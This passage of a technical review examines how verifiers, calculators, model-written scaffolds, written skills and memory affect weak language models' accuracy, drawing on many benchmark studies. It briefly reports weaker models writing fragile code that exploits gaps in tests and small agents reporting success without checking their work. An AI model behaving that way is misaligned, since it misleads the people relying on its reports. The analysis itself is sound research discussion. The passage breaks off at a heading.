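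Suppose each attempt is right with probability $p$, right answers always pass, and wrong answers pass with probability $f$. On any attempt, the program accepts a right answer with probability $p$ and a wrong one with probability $(1-p)f$. An accepted answer is therefore right with probability

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}.$$

More attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be right, because the number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. With $f = 0.1$, accepted answers are right 71% of the time for a model with $p = 0.2$ and 98% of the time for one with $p = 0.8$. To match the 80% accuracy of the strong model's single attempts, the weak model would need a test that passes no more than 6.25% of wrong answers.

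The limit takes a while to appear. For the model with $p = 0.2$, the formula gives these chances of ending with a right answer:

| Attempts allowed | Test passes 10% of wrong answers | Perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 34% | 36% |
| 5 | 58% | 67% |
| 20 | 71% | 99% |
| 100 | 71% | 100% |

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves a general version of this result for tasks of varying difficulty. With few attempts, an imperfect verifier works almost as well as a perfect one that accepts the same share of right answers. The shortfall is at most the number of attempts times the average chance that the imperfect one accepts a wrong answer. An experiment with few attempts can therefore make resampling look much more promising than it is.

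#### Programs that pass and are still wrong

Stroebl and colleagues tested the idea on the Python problems in HumanEval and MBPP, using each benchmark's standard tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to decide which programs were correct. In one problem, a program has to return only the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B, an older open model, wrote a program that also rounded every number down to an integer. The program passed the standard tests, which contained only integers, but failed a hidden test with decimals.

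Among programs that passed the standard tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Several models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile code that exploits gaps in the tests. But the formula predicts much of this pattern even if every model's wrong programs pass equally often, because a weaker model writes more wrong programs for each right one, so a larger share of its accepted programs is wrong.

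Additional attempts can also be worth less than nothing if wrong programs are costly. Stroebl and colleagues model this with easy and hard tasks, using values they observed for Llama-3.1-8B on HumanEval. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy, and each attempt at them succeeds 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, with a success rate of 13%. A quarter of wrong programs pass the tests. Following 100 tasks through the first three attempts gives:

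| Attempt | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55.9 | 11.0 |
| Second | 8.5 | 6.1 |
| Third | 2.8 | 3.9 |

The first attempts solve most of the easy tasks, so later attempts are mostly on hard ones, where most accepted programs are wrong. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, it's best to stop after two attempts. In the experiments, when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown, even if attempts were free. If the harm was great enough, it was better not to use the weak model at all.

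These results depend on the tests. Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people, which often aren't available for new problems. Tests written by a model could have larger gaps or reject correct programs. Better tests raise the limit. *T1* (2025), which uses tools to help small models check answers, proves for a simplified case that rejecting more wrong answers always makes re-ranking more accurate.

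#### What a perfect checker changes

If no wrong answer can pass, then $f = 0$ and every accepted answer is right, however weak the model. A weaker model just needs more attempts. The average is $1/p$, which is five attempts at a success rate of 20% and 100 at 1%. A model that never produces a right answer still gains nothing, and a very weak one may cost more to run than a strong model that succeeds on its first attempt.

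Proof checkers come closest to this ideal. These programs verify each step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean. A checker may fail to accept some valid proofs, for instance because it runs out of time, but then the model only has to try again. However, someone still has to translate the original problem into the formal language, and a checker can't detect that a proof answers the wrong question.

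Comparing an answer with a known solution is a weaker check. For *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions by Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Some solutions reached the right final answer through faulty reasoning, and this happened across models, benchmarks and methods, including re-ranking and tree search. More sampling didn't make such solutions significantly less common. The problem is worst for a measure that counts a question as solved if any of $N$ attempts gives the right answer, since one lucky attempt is enough. Language models, even GPT-4o, were unreliable at finding the faulty reasoning, so using one as a second verifier would have caught only some of these solutions.

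## Tools, written procedures and memory that help weak models

A proof checker can make a weak model's output reliable because the checking doesn't depend on the model. Other tools, such as calculators, do part of the model's work. Wei and colleagues added a calculator to their chain-of-thought experiments in 2022, and it helped a weak model far more than a strong one.

### A calculator for chains of thought

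After the model wrote its usual chain of thought, a short program recalculated each equation and carried the corrected result into the equations that followed. On the MAWPS word problems, this raised UL2 20B's score from 19.1% to 42.7%, but PaLM 540B's only from 93.3% to 93.5%. The program removed 29% of UL2's errors and only 3% of PaLM's, so PaLM's smaller room for improvement doesn't fully explain the difference.

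The calculator supplied correct arithmetic, but the model still had to choose the numbers and operations. A calculator would not have helped PaLM 62B when it multiplied 4 feet by 6 inches in the wire problem, because its arithmetic (4 × 6 = 24) was already correct. On GSM8K, where problems take more steps, UL2 scored only 6.9% even with the calculator. That is roughly what the compounding formula gives for a model with perfect arithmetic that sets up each of four steps correctly half the time ($0.5^4 \approx 6\%$).

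### Strong models writing scaffolds for a weaker one

Code can take over much more than arithmetic from a model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, one model (the builder) wrote a scaffold, and a usually weaker model (the target) answered questions inside it. The builder received 195 example questions with answers, tested its drafts on them, and then handed over a finished program to be used on 3,900 questions the builder had never seen.

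The questions came from four tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. The table shows the results with GPT-5.4-mini as the target. The GPT-5.5 column averages six scaffolds, and the last column gives the average share, across builders, of questions that program code answered by itself.

| Test | What it asks | No scaffold | GPT-5.5's scaffolds | Answered by code |
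|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | Whether a character knows about a change | 50.3% | 100% | 94% |
| Hi-ToM | What one character thinks another thinks, up to four levels deep | 56.9% | 80.3% | 51% |
| MMToM-QA | What someone's actions reveal about their goals or beliefs | 41.2% | 84.2% | 44% |
| MuMA-ToM | What several people believe about each other's goals | 46.9% | 85.7% | 36% |

The best single scaffold, also by GPT-5.5, raised GPT-5.4-mini's average over the four tests from 48.8% to 91.2%. The stronger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% without a scaffold, and GPT-5.4-mini reached 93.9% with a human-designed one. All 57 scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini beat its baseline, by 27.5 points on average.

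Part of the gain probably came from fixing a poor baseline. MMToM-QA questions have two options, so 41.2% is worse than guessing. On BigToM, which also has two options, even the much stronger Gemini-3.5-flash scored only 49% with the same naive prompt, although it scored 98% on MuMA-ToM. Every scaffold forced the target's answers into a fixed format and read them strictly, so the effect of doing this can't be separated from the scaffolds' other effects.

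Nearly all the scaffolds also used routing, in which the program identifies which test a question came from and applies a procedure written for that test. Most had a rule for questions whose answer is the *least* likely option, and those scaffolds scored 9 points higher on average than the rest. The seven that added a verification pass scored about 10 points lower than the others. Neither difference shows cause and effect, because better builders may have favoured different techniques.

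The good scaffolds differed from the others most in how much they left to code. The share of questions that code answered had a correlation of 0.72 with the final score. Code can work so well on BigToM because the benchmark's template-based stories tend to make explicit whether a character saw an event. Suppose Ana leaves her keys in a drawer and someone moves them. She knows where they are only if she saw the move, so a program can look for the statement about whether she saw it and choose the answer without calling a model.

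Calling the result "GPT-5.4-mini's score" is therefore slightly misleading. In the run that reached 91.2%, code answered 86% of the questions, so the model answered only about one in seven. In a run with a scaffold by Claude Opus 4.7, code answered nearly all of them and the score was 87.9%. These two scores mostly measure the builder's program, and rules that fit these four tests might fail on stories written differently. But a scaffold by Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.0% with code answering only 46% of the questions, so a good scaffold could also leave many of the questions to the target model.

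How much the scaffolds helped depended heavily on the builder. GPT-5.5's scaffolds brought GPT-5.4-mini to 87.5% on average, while Grok-0.1's brought it to only 56.3%. With Opus 4.7 as the builder, the average rose from 71.1% at the model's lowest reasoning effort to 85.6% at its highest. Testing more drafts on the example questions made little difference. GPT-5.4-mini also wrote scaffolds for itself, which raised its score by 17 to 22 points. So it could improve its own results, provided it could test its ideas against known answers.

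#### A stronger target

Five builders wrote scaffolds for both GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash. On average, GPT-5.4-mini gained 26 points and Gemini gained 11. *AI4AI at Test-Time* attributes this difference to headroom, the room a model has left to improve, which had a correlation of 0.75 with the gain. Some of that correlation is automatic because both quantities depend on the baseline score. The gains were much closer as a share of each model's initial errors, at 51% for GPT-5.4-mini and 46% for Gemini.

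However, only GPT-5.4-mini improved on all four tests. For Gemini, 96% of the gain came from BigToM, the test that rules can almost solve. Its average fell from 82% to 77% on Hi-ToM and from 98% to 96% on MuMA-ToM. Out of 20 pairings of builder and test, Gemini lost accuracy in nine and GPT-5.4-mini in none.

Revision raises accuracy only when it fixes more answers than it spoils, which explains much of this. The eight best scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini fixed 83% of its wrong answers on average and spoiled 7% of its right ones. At these rates, a scaffold stops helping once baseline accuracy exceeds 0.83/(0.83 + 0.07), or about 92%. Gemini's baseline on MuMA-ToM was already above that.

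#### The errors that remained

These eight scaffolds nearly solved BigToM, but code couldn't handle the harder parts of the other tests. On Hi-ToM, accuracy was 99.9% for plain questions of fact and 70.0% for beliefs nested four levels deep. Stories with deception were harder than those without it. On MMToM-QA, accuracy was 68.0% on the lowest-scoring type of question about a person's goal. The person's actions often fit several goals, so the answer depends on weighing probabilities.

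Together, the top scaffolds fixed 97% of the baseline errors, more than any one fixed alone. But a system could reach that figure in practice only by choosing the right scaffold for each question.

### Keeping a very small model at work

GPT-5.4-mini is weak only compared with newer and larger models. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) presents a scaffold for models with one to nine billion parameters that run on a home computer. It is built for tasks that take many steps and must produce usable files. Small models' typical failures on such tasks include stopping before the files exist, repeating one action until the budget runs out, and reporting success without checking.

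Mingbird controls when the model stops. When the model signals that it is finished, the program runs checks on the working folder and rejects the signal if they fail. It also detects repeated actions and keeps the prompt short. This external feedback concerns the process more than the subject of the task.

A Gemma 4 model with two billion parameters scored 0.821 out of 1, with partial credit, in the Mingbird scaffold and 0.271 in the best of three other open scaffolds. Of its 54 runs in the other scaffolds, 53 ended within two minutes, although the limit was at least 90 minutes, and 31 scored zero, so the low score isn't a sign that the model tried the tasks and failed.

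Mingbird averaged 0.886 across four models with 2 to 35 billion parameters, and the best alternative averaged 0.631. Most of this gap comes from the two-billion-parameter model, with which the alternative can't have scored above 0.271. The alternative must therefore have averaged at least 0.75 with the other three models, where Mingbird averaged about 0.91.

These comparisons need some caution because Wang and Huang evaluated their own system, Mingbird, on their own tasks with their own scorer. They ran everything on Windows, while the rival scaffolds were designed for large cloud models and Unix-like systems. One rival also recorded eight lost connections as completed runs. The gap of 0.55 therefore reflects both help for a small model and ordinary compatibility problems. However, Wang and Huang published the tasks and individual results, and Mingbird came first or tied for first in all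 three parts of an outside benchmark, $\tau^2$-bench.

The better evidence is an ablation on 18 tasks that weren't used in the design. Switching off five of the six completion checks lowered the score by 0.152 (95% confidence interval 0.064 to 0.246). Putting the same instruction in the task text instead didn't close the gap. Evidently the models could do more of the work than they did when they decided for themselves that it was done. But in separate tests of individual features, two changed what the model did without a detectable effect on the score, three never came into play, and one removed the information it was meant to protect.

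### Procedures that people write

Written instructions from someone who knows the job can also help a model. A skill is a folder of instructions for a class of tasks, sometimes with scripts or reference files, that an agent can open when it needs them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 87 tasks, with and without skills that people had selected. With the skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations improved.

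In one task, agents use records of water flow to find river stations at risk of flooding. Without the skill, they improvised a threshold or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and passed in 1.9% of runs. With the skill, which included the distribution that US government hydrologists use and instructions for fitting it, they passed in 68.5%. Asking a model to think longer wouldn't reliably lead it to that convention.

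A weak model still has to follow the instructions, and not all of them could. These are some of the results with the same scaffold, OpenHands:

| Model | No skills | With skills | Gain | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% | +15.8 | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7% | 54.1% | +8.4 | 15.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% | +25.7 | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 29.9% | 41.4% | +11.5 | 16.4% |
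| MiniMax M3 | 29.7% | 53.0% | +23.3 | 33.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 34.9% | +16.8 | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 20.1% | +4.1 | 4.9% |

The weakest model gained least, possibly because a model needs a minimum level of ability to use a procedure. If so, baseline accuracy doesn't show where that minimum is. MiniMax M2.7 started only two points higher than the weakest model but gained four times as much. GPT-5.4 Mini and MiniMax M3 had almost the same baseline, yet one gained twice as much as the other.

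Li and colleagues point out that MiniMax M2.7 with skills beat GLM 5.1 without them, so a written procedure can partly make up for a weaker model, but only if the stronger model doesn't have one too. When both had skills, GLM's lead grew from 14.6 to 23.5 points.

More instruction wasn't always better. Skills of short or ordinary length added 19 to 21.5 points, while the longest, used in only five tasks, added 0.7. On 13 of the 87 tasks, skills lowered the average score. In the cases Li and colleagues examined, the skill typically prescribed a more elaborate method than the task needed, replaced a better approach the model would have taken without it, or led the model to use a tool it couldn't debug.

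The average gain is also close to a best case. The organisers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and they chose skills from the top quarter by quality. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, object that the hardest part is deciding which knowledge is relevant, and that someone has already done this for the agent. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested this on 84 of the same tasks. Performance dropped substantially when agents had to decide whether to load the skills, and when they had to find them among irrelevant ones.

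### Procedures that models write for themselves

Li and colleagues tested whether three strong models could write their own skills, which would remove the need for people to supply the expertise. In one session, the model looked at a task and wrote skills for it, under instructions not to solve it directly. In a second session, a fresh copy of the model attempted the task with only those skills.

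| Model and scaffold | No skills | Self-written | Selected by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Self-written skills were worse than none, but how much worse seems to depend on the set-up. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier version of the benchmark in which self-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points, while curated ones raised them by 16.2, about the same as in the current version.

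Bad advice explains only part of the loss. Li and colleagues read 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs and found that in ten of them the agent never opened the skills. In a Claude Code run, writing the skill used up the session before the agent had produced the required file. Some self-written skills did contain errors. One gave a 3D scan's units as millimetres and converted them, which made the calculated mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. But the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so it is unclear whether even this was an error. Skills that an agent never opened can't explain why its score fell 11 points, so some of the loss remains unexplained.

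The scaffolds GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself did much better than these skills, even though it is a weaker model than any of the three. The tasks were different, but GPT-5.4-mini could also run each draft on questions with known answers and see what failed, which the skill writers could not do.

#### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Being able to test a draft isn't sufficient either, as an earlier experiment had found. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a simple scaffold called an improver. It takes a program and a way to score it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. An improver is itself a program, so it can be applied to its own code. If $\hat{u}(I)$ is the average score of the solutions that improver $I$ produces, and $L$ is the language model, each round computes

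$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L).$$

The test task was to learn a hidden rule from strings of ten bits. Each string is labeled by whether an unknown subset of its bits adds up to an odd or an even number, and a few of the labels are wrong. With GPT-4, the average score rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. GPT-4 reinvented several known search methods, including one similar to tree of thoughts. One of its improved scaffolds also beat the original on five other tasks, including satisfiability problems, where the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%.

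Average performance fell with GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral. Only three of GPT-3.5's 25 runs (12%) improved the score by at least 3%. Mixtral's decline was more gradual, partly because most of its changes were trivial, such as better documentation.

GPT-3.5 usually had reasonable ideas but implemented them too simply or incorrectly. In one case it proposed replacing random pieces of text in a program, with a small probability for each line. A short solution might still work after this, but the improver's own code was longer and so more likely to break. Such faults can compound because each improver writes the next one.

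Doing the task and improving the scaffold turned out to be different abilities. With the original scaffold, GPT-3.5 scored 65% and GPT-4 only 61%, mainly because GPT-4 wrote more ambitious solutions that ran out of time. GPT-3.5, the weaker model, still failed to improve on its higher baseline. Zelikman and colleagues had each model both write and run its scaffolds, so the main comparison doesn't separate the two roles. The theory-of-mind experiment does separate them, and GPT-5.4-mini benefited far more from GPT-5.5's scaffolds than from its own.

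### Memory of earlier attempts

Agents can also learn from records of their own or other agents' past runs without changing their weights. Two 2026 studies tested whether strong or weak models benefit more and got different results.

#### One related case

Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *REM*, gave agents 99 software bugs to fix and a pool of 300 solved cases. They condensed each past run, which could exceed 100,000 tokens, into a document of about 270 tokens describing the fault's location and cause, the fix, and how the agent checked it. Each new run began with the document for the case that seemed most closely related.

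The researchers tested five models. The three weakest, which fixed at most 31.3% of the bugs unaided, gained 4.0, 4.1 and 1.0 points from the document. The two strongest lost accuracy with every form of memory tested, and Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. This also happened when the researchers supplied the document the benchmark labels as correct, so poor retrieval wasn't the cause. Their explanation is that the document helps an agent that doesn't know where to look but displaces the reasoning of one that would have found the fault itself.

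The comparison uses one run per model. A gain of four points is four bugs, and Sonnet 4.5's results without memory varied between 23 and 26 bugs over three runs. Over those three runs, its gain from the document was 2.0 points instead of 4.1. Opus 4.8's loss of eight bugs is harder to attribute to chance. Opus lost with every form of memory, but this adds little evidence because Chen and colleagues compared them all with the same single run without memory. If that run was lucky, every form would look harmful.

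#### Many general rules

Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, had each model write its own memory. After each practice task in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps, the model wrote one to three short lessons, with the benchmark's verdict to tell it whether it had succeeded. The system then merged near-duplicates into guidelines. These are the shares of 168 test tasks that each model completed, except that Gemma-4-31B's figures cover only 164 of them:

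| Model | No memory | All guidelines | Best configuration tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% | 95.2% (all 207) |
| GLM-5 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% (all 72) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8% | 89.3% | 89.3% (all 191) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 63.4% | 64.6% | 64.6% (all 87) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9% | 51.2% | 55.4% (about 29) |

DeepSeek-V3.2 kept improving as it received more guidelines, from 82.7% with 12 to 89.3% with all 191. The weaker gpt-oss-120b did best when the system selected about 29 guidelines for each task. Jayaram and colleagues conclude that the right amount of memory depends on the model, and that a strong model can use more.

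That conclusion is about the best number of guidelines, not the size of the gain. The weakest model, gpt-oss-120b, gained the most points, 11.3 with all its guidelines and 15.5 with the selected ones, but DeepSeek eliminated a larger share of its failures (47%, against 26% for gpt-oss-120b). Selecting guidelines raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 51.2% to 55.4%, a modest advantage of seven tasks when the researchers treat differences under about five as noise. They also chose the best configuration by its result on the test tasks, which tends to inflate its score.

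Gemma-4-31B's performance hardly changed, and Jayaram and colleagues call it too weak to apply its memory. This is hard to reconcile with the result for gpt-oss-120b, which had a much lower baseline and gained far more. Gemma may have written less useful guidelines or been worse at following them. Every model wrote its own guidelines, so the experiment doesn't show which.

A lesson can also be wrong even when the model has learned it many times. One guideline, merged by the system from several lessons, was to keep requesting pages of results until a page had fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the app returned five items per page by default, so the agent stopped after the first page, and a person had to rewrite the guideline.

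The two studies gave the agents different kinds of help, so their results don't directly contradict each other. AppWorld's tasks repeat the same procedural traps, and a rule about pages applies whenever an agent reads a list. A past bug fix is a single case that may resemble the new bug only superficially, and a strong agent can lose time by following it. GPT-5.5 began at 92.3% in AppWorld and did no worse with 207 guidelines, so a high baseline doesn't by itself make memory harmful.

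## Whether scaffolding multiplies competence or replaces it

Chain-of-thought prompting widened the lead of the larger PaLM models over the smallest one, but scaffolds written by stronger models can bring a weak model almost level with a strong one. Whether a technique widens or narrows the gap between models therefore helps show whether it builds on competence or replaces it.

### Four claims about gain

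Let $A_0(M)$ again be the baseline accuracy of model $M$, and $A_T(M)$ its accuracy with technique $T$. There are four simple claims about how the two are related:

| Claim | Formula | Gap between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute | $A_T(M) \approx k$ for every model | Almost disappears |
| Addition | $A_T(M) = A_0(M) + d$ | Stays the same |
| Multiplier | $A_T(M) = m\,A_0(M)$, with $m > 1$ | Grows by a factor of $m$ |
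| Conditional | $A_T(M) > A_0(M)$ only if $a(M) \geq a^*$ | Grows if only the stronger model has the ability |

In the last row, $a(M)$ is the model's level of one ability, such as judging partial solutions, and $a^*$ is the level the technique needs.

PaLM's GSM8K scores with chain-of-thought prompting allow a test:

| Model | Baseline | Chain of thought | Points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 | 0.84 |
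| PaLM 62B | 9.6% | 29.9% | +20.3 | 3.1 |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9% | 56.9% | +39.0 | 3.2 |

The models' final scores are far apart, so the technique was no substitute for a better model. It also didn't add a fixed number of points, since the gains were unequal. The two larger models' scores both rose by a factor of just over 3. The same multiplier would have taken PaLM 8B to about 15%, or roughly 145 more correct answers than it gave. Chance could explain PaLM 8B's small loss, but not a shortfall of that size.

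A multiplier above one can't make a model worse, so the losses of other small models, such as GPT 6.7B's on ASDiv, also count against the claim that the technique multiplies competence by a constant. The conditional claim fits better. The technique needs something that the small models lacked, and it roughly tripled the scores of the PaLM models that had it. Even for those models, the multiplier can't stay constant as baselines rise, because a model with a baseline above 31% would need a score above 100%.

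### Points, ratios and odds

"The same gain" depends on the unit. The odds of a right answer are the ratio $p/(1-p)$ from the break-even condition, and an odds ratio compares the odds with and without the technique. Here are three invented models:

| Baseline | With technique | Points | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | +4 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 70% | +20 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 96% | 99% | +3 | 1.03 | 4.1 |

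The middle model gained the most in percentage points, the weakest gained the most by ratio, and the strongest gained the most by odds ratio. When accuracy is near 0%, the ratio and the odds ratio are nearly equal, and both can be large even if only a few answers have changed. When accuracy is near 100%, percentage points and ratios have almost no room to grow, but the odds ratio still reflects the strongest model's drop in errors from 4% to 1%.

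The comparison between PaLM models depends on the unit. The ratios for the 62B and 540B versions are almost equal, but the odds ratios are 4.0 and 6.1, so the technique helped the larger model more on that scale. Whether a technique helps or hurts doesn't depend on the unit, because a loss in points is also a ratio below one and an odds ratio below one. Evidence that a technique makes weak models worse is therefore more reliable than any ranking of its gains.

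### Techniques that widen or narrow the gap

*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, compares three sizes of GPT-5.4 in Terminus 2, a coding scaffold that offers only a command line, and in OpenAI's own Codex. Switching to Codex raised the full model's score from 50.5% to 54.7%, the mini version's from 38.3% to 50.7% and the nano version's from 37.4% to 52.1%, so the smallest model overtook the middle one. This is close to the pattern expected if scaffolding replaces competence, although a general coding tool doesn't contain the solutions. Perhaps the plain command line held the small models back more than the full one.

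The table compares this with other techniques, giving the gap in points between a weaker and a stronger model:

| Technique and test | Models | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, GSM8K | PaLM 62B and 540B | 8.3 | 27.0 |
| Skills selected by people, SkillsBench | MiniMax M2.7 and GLM 5.1 | 14.6 | 23.5 |
| Each model's best scaffold, LongHarness Bench | GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6-sol | 50.5 | 25.5 |
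| Codex instead of Terminus 2, SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 | 13.1 | 2.6 |
| Scaffolds by other models, Hi-ToM | GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash | 25 | 4 |

Chain-of-thought prompting leaves all the work to the model, and it widened the gap between stronger and weaker models. Written skills add knowledge, but the model still has to carry out the instructions, and the stronger model again gained more. The gap narrowed when the scaffold took over part of the work or gave the model a better way to do it. Qwen3.8-27B's rise from 0% to 38.5% in *LongHarness Bench* doesn't fit the idea that scaffolding multiplies competence either, because any multiple of zero is zero. Even if the model's true baseline was 1%, the scaffold would have had to multiply it by 38.5.

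The same scaffold can also help a model on one task and harm it on another. OpenCode raised GPT-5.6-sol's accuracy at tracing what a program does from 94% to 96%, but lowered its accuracy at finding pairs of equivalent programs from 44% to zero. A single average hides this difference, so each of the four claims can apply only to one technique on one kind of task, not to scaffolding as a whole.

### The argument that scaffolds can't rescue weak models

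The conditional claim rests on an argument with three premises:

1. An elicitation technique only rearranges calls to the model.
2. Each call needs an ability, such as taking reliable steps, writing useful criticism or judging soundly.
3. Weak models lack that ability.

It follows that the technique can't rescue them. Each premise is partly right, and each faces a serious objection.

#### What rearranged calls can compute

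Many simple calls to a model can together solve a problem that no single call can. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, prove this for the task of deciding whether a route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links. The model only has to determine whether one given point links directly to another. A program keeps a list of the points it has reached, queries the model about the links from each and adds any new points to the list. When there are no new points to add, a route exists only if the destination is on the list.

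A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve every case of this problem in one pass, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory holds. The limit remains even if the model can write a chain of thought whose length grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. A longer chain can remove the limit, which is one reason to see chain-of-thought prompting and external search as related methods.

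Gai and colleagues also put a small model inside a search scaffold and trained a second model of the same size on records of the search. On nested brackets and a box-pushing puzzle, the second model never caught up with the scaffold, whatever the amount or format of the training data, though larger models did. On competition mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B reached 43.6% in a scaffold that made 85 calls to propose and combine solutions. A copy trained on the transcripts leveled off near 36% in a single pass, while a trained model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap.

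So a program can do more with a model's answers than rearrange them. But the proof assumes that the model answers every question about a link correctly. If the model often invents links, the program will report routes that don't exist. The scaffold requires the model to take only one small step at a time instead of solving the whole problem, but a model that can't take that step still gains nothing.

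#### Where the competence sits

Another objection to the premise is that many scaffolds contain more than calls to the model. A calculator does arithmetic, a database supplies facts, and a stronger model can write rules for a weaker one. The usual reply is that the scaffold is then supplying the competence, and the weak model is no more capable than before.

*AI4AI at Test-Time* supports both views. It attributes the gains on its theory-of-mind tests mainly to moving unreliable reasoning into code, but it also describes scaffolding as recovering competence that the weaker model has and fails to use. Each description may fit some of the questions. Code that answers a question without calling the model can't be recovering the model's competence, but a scaffold that only makes the model answer in a readable form relies on competence the model already had.

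The reply is reasonable, but it saves the argument by narrowing it to techniques that bring in nothing from outside. It can also become circular if every scaffold that works counts as having brought its own competence. A fair test is to keep the scaffold and replace the model. With scaffolding, the gap between GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash almost closed on Hi-ToM, so the choice of model mattered little. On MuMA-ToM the gap only halved, from 51 points to 25, so performance there still depended much more on the model. Each model had its own scaffolds, so this is only a rough version of the test.

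The distinction between multiplying competence and replacing it matters to anyone who wants to know what the model will do on a task nobody has written rules for, though someone who only needs answers can ignore it.

#### How much ability each call needs

Each call to the model may need only a little of the relevant ability. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with 60% accuracy and makes independent errors. A majority vote among three answers is right 64.8% of the time, and a vote among 101 answers is right about 98% of the time. If a perfect checker can pick out correct answers, the model only needs to succeed occasionally.

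But voting also requires a minimum accuracy. At 40% accuracy, a vote among three answers is right only 35.2% of the time, and more votes make it worse. Real errors also aren't independent. A model that misreads a question will often misread it the same way each time, in which case 101 answers are little more useful than one. The premise still holds in a weaker form, in which each call needs to carry some information about the right answer and the rest of the scaffold determines how much is needed.

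#### Abilities that a model has but doesn't use

A model can have an ability and still score low. Hu and colleagues built a modular scaffold, NanoHarness, and tested it on ProgramBench, where a model has to write a program that matches an existing one. In the simplest scaffold, Qwen3.7-Max sometimes ran the existing program far too often and used up its budget. In one case it ran the program 133 times and passed 25% of the tests, but with NanoHarness it did 43 runs and passed 68%. In another case it started writing after only three runs and passed 62%, while NanoHarness led it to do 45 runs and pass 75%.

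The model was the same in both scaffolds, so it could already write the better programs. Overall, NanoHarness raised its score by 7.4 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 6.2. Both models are strong, but Mingbird's completion checks similarly got much smaller models to do more work.

An example on the other side is *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), which tested models on questions about sellers choosing locations in a market. A scaffold that split the reasoning into stages lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score on all eight questions. The paper attributes this to the model lacking the depth of reasoning to use the stages. That may be right, but the evidence for it is the same drop in scores it is meant to explain. The claim that scaffolds help only sufficiently capable models can be tested only if someone measures the relevant ability separately, as in the tree-search experiments that varied the verifier's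 accuracy.

### Coding agents as a test

Coding agents have been tested with many combinations of model and scaffold. In their June 2026 survey, Guo and colleagues list scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked software issues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while the entries for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. If the scaffolds account for both ranges, they made a difference of 20 points for the weaker model and 4.4 for the stronger ones, whereas a multiplier would have helped the stronger models more.

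Some of that contrast arises because Opus had less room to improve. From their lowest scores, Sonnet could gain 66.4 points and Opus 26.8. The best scaffold removed 30% of Sonnet's failures and 16% of Opus's, so by this measure Sonnet's improvement was about twice as large as Opus's, compared with more than four times as large in points.

A bigger problem is that the comparison mixes models. The 73.2% belongs to Opus 4 and the 77.6% to Opus 4.5. Opus 4 scored 67.6% in another scaffold, while Opus 4.5's two scores, 76.8% and 77.6%, differ by four issues. The lowest Sonnet score, 33.6%, is also labeled June 2024, while the other Sonnet scores come from the October 2024 version wherever the survey specifies one. If the 33.6% belongs to an older model, the remaining Sonnet scores range from 49.0% to 53.6%, a spread of 4.6 points, and the contrast with Opus disappears.

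Hu and colleagues give a cleaner comparison from the same benchmark's leaderboard. It shows what three models gained when a scaffold with shell and editing tools replaced the minimal mini-SWE-agent:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Gain | Failures removed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | +10.4 | 22% | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | +7.5 | 21% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | +5.6 | 17% | 1.3 |

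The gain in points fell by almost half, but the share of failures removed fell much less. Most of the decline came from stronger models having fewer failures left to fix.

#### Why addition fails

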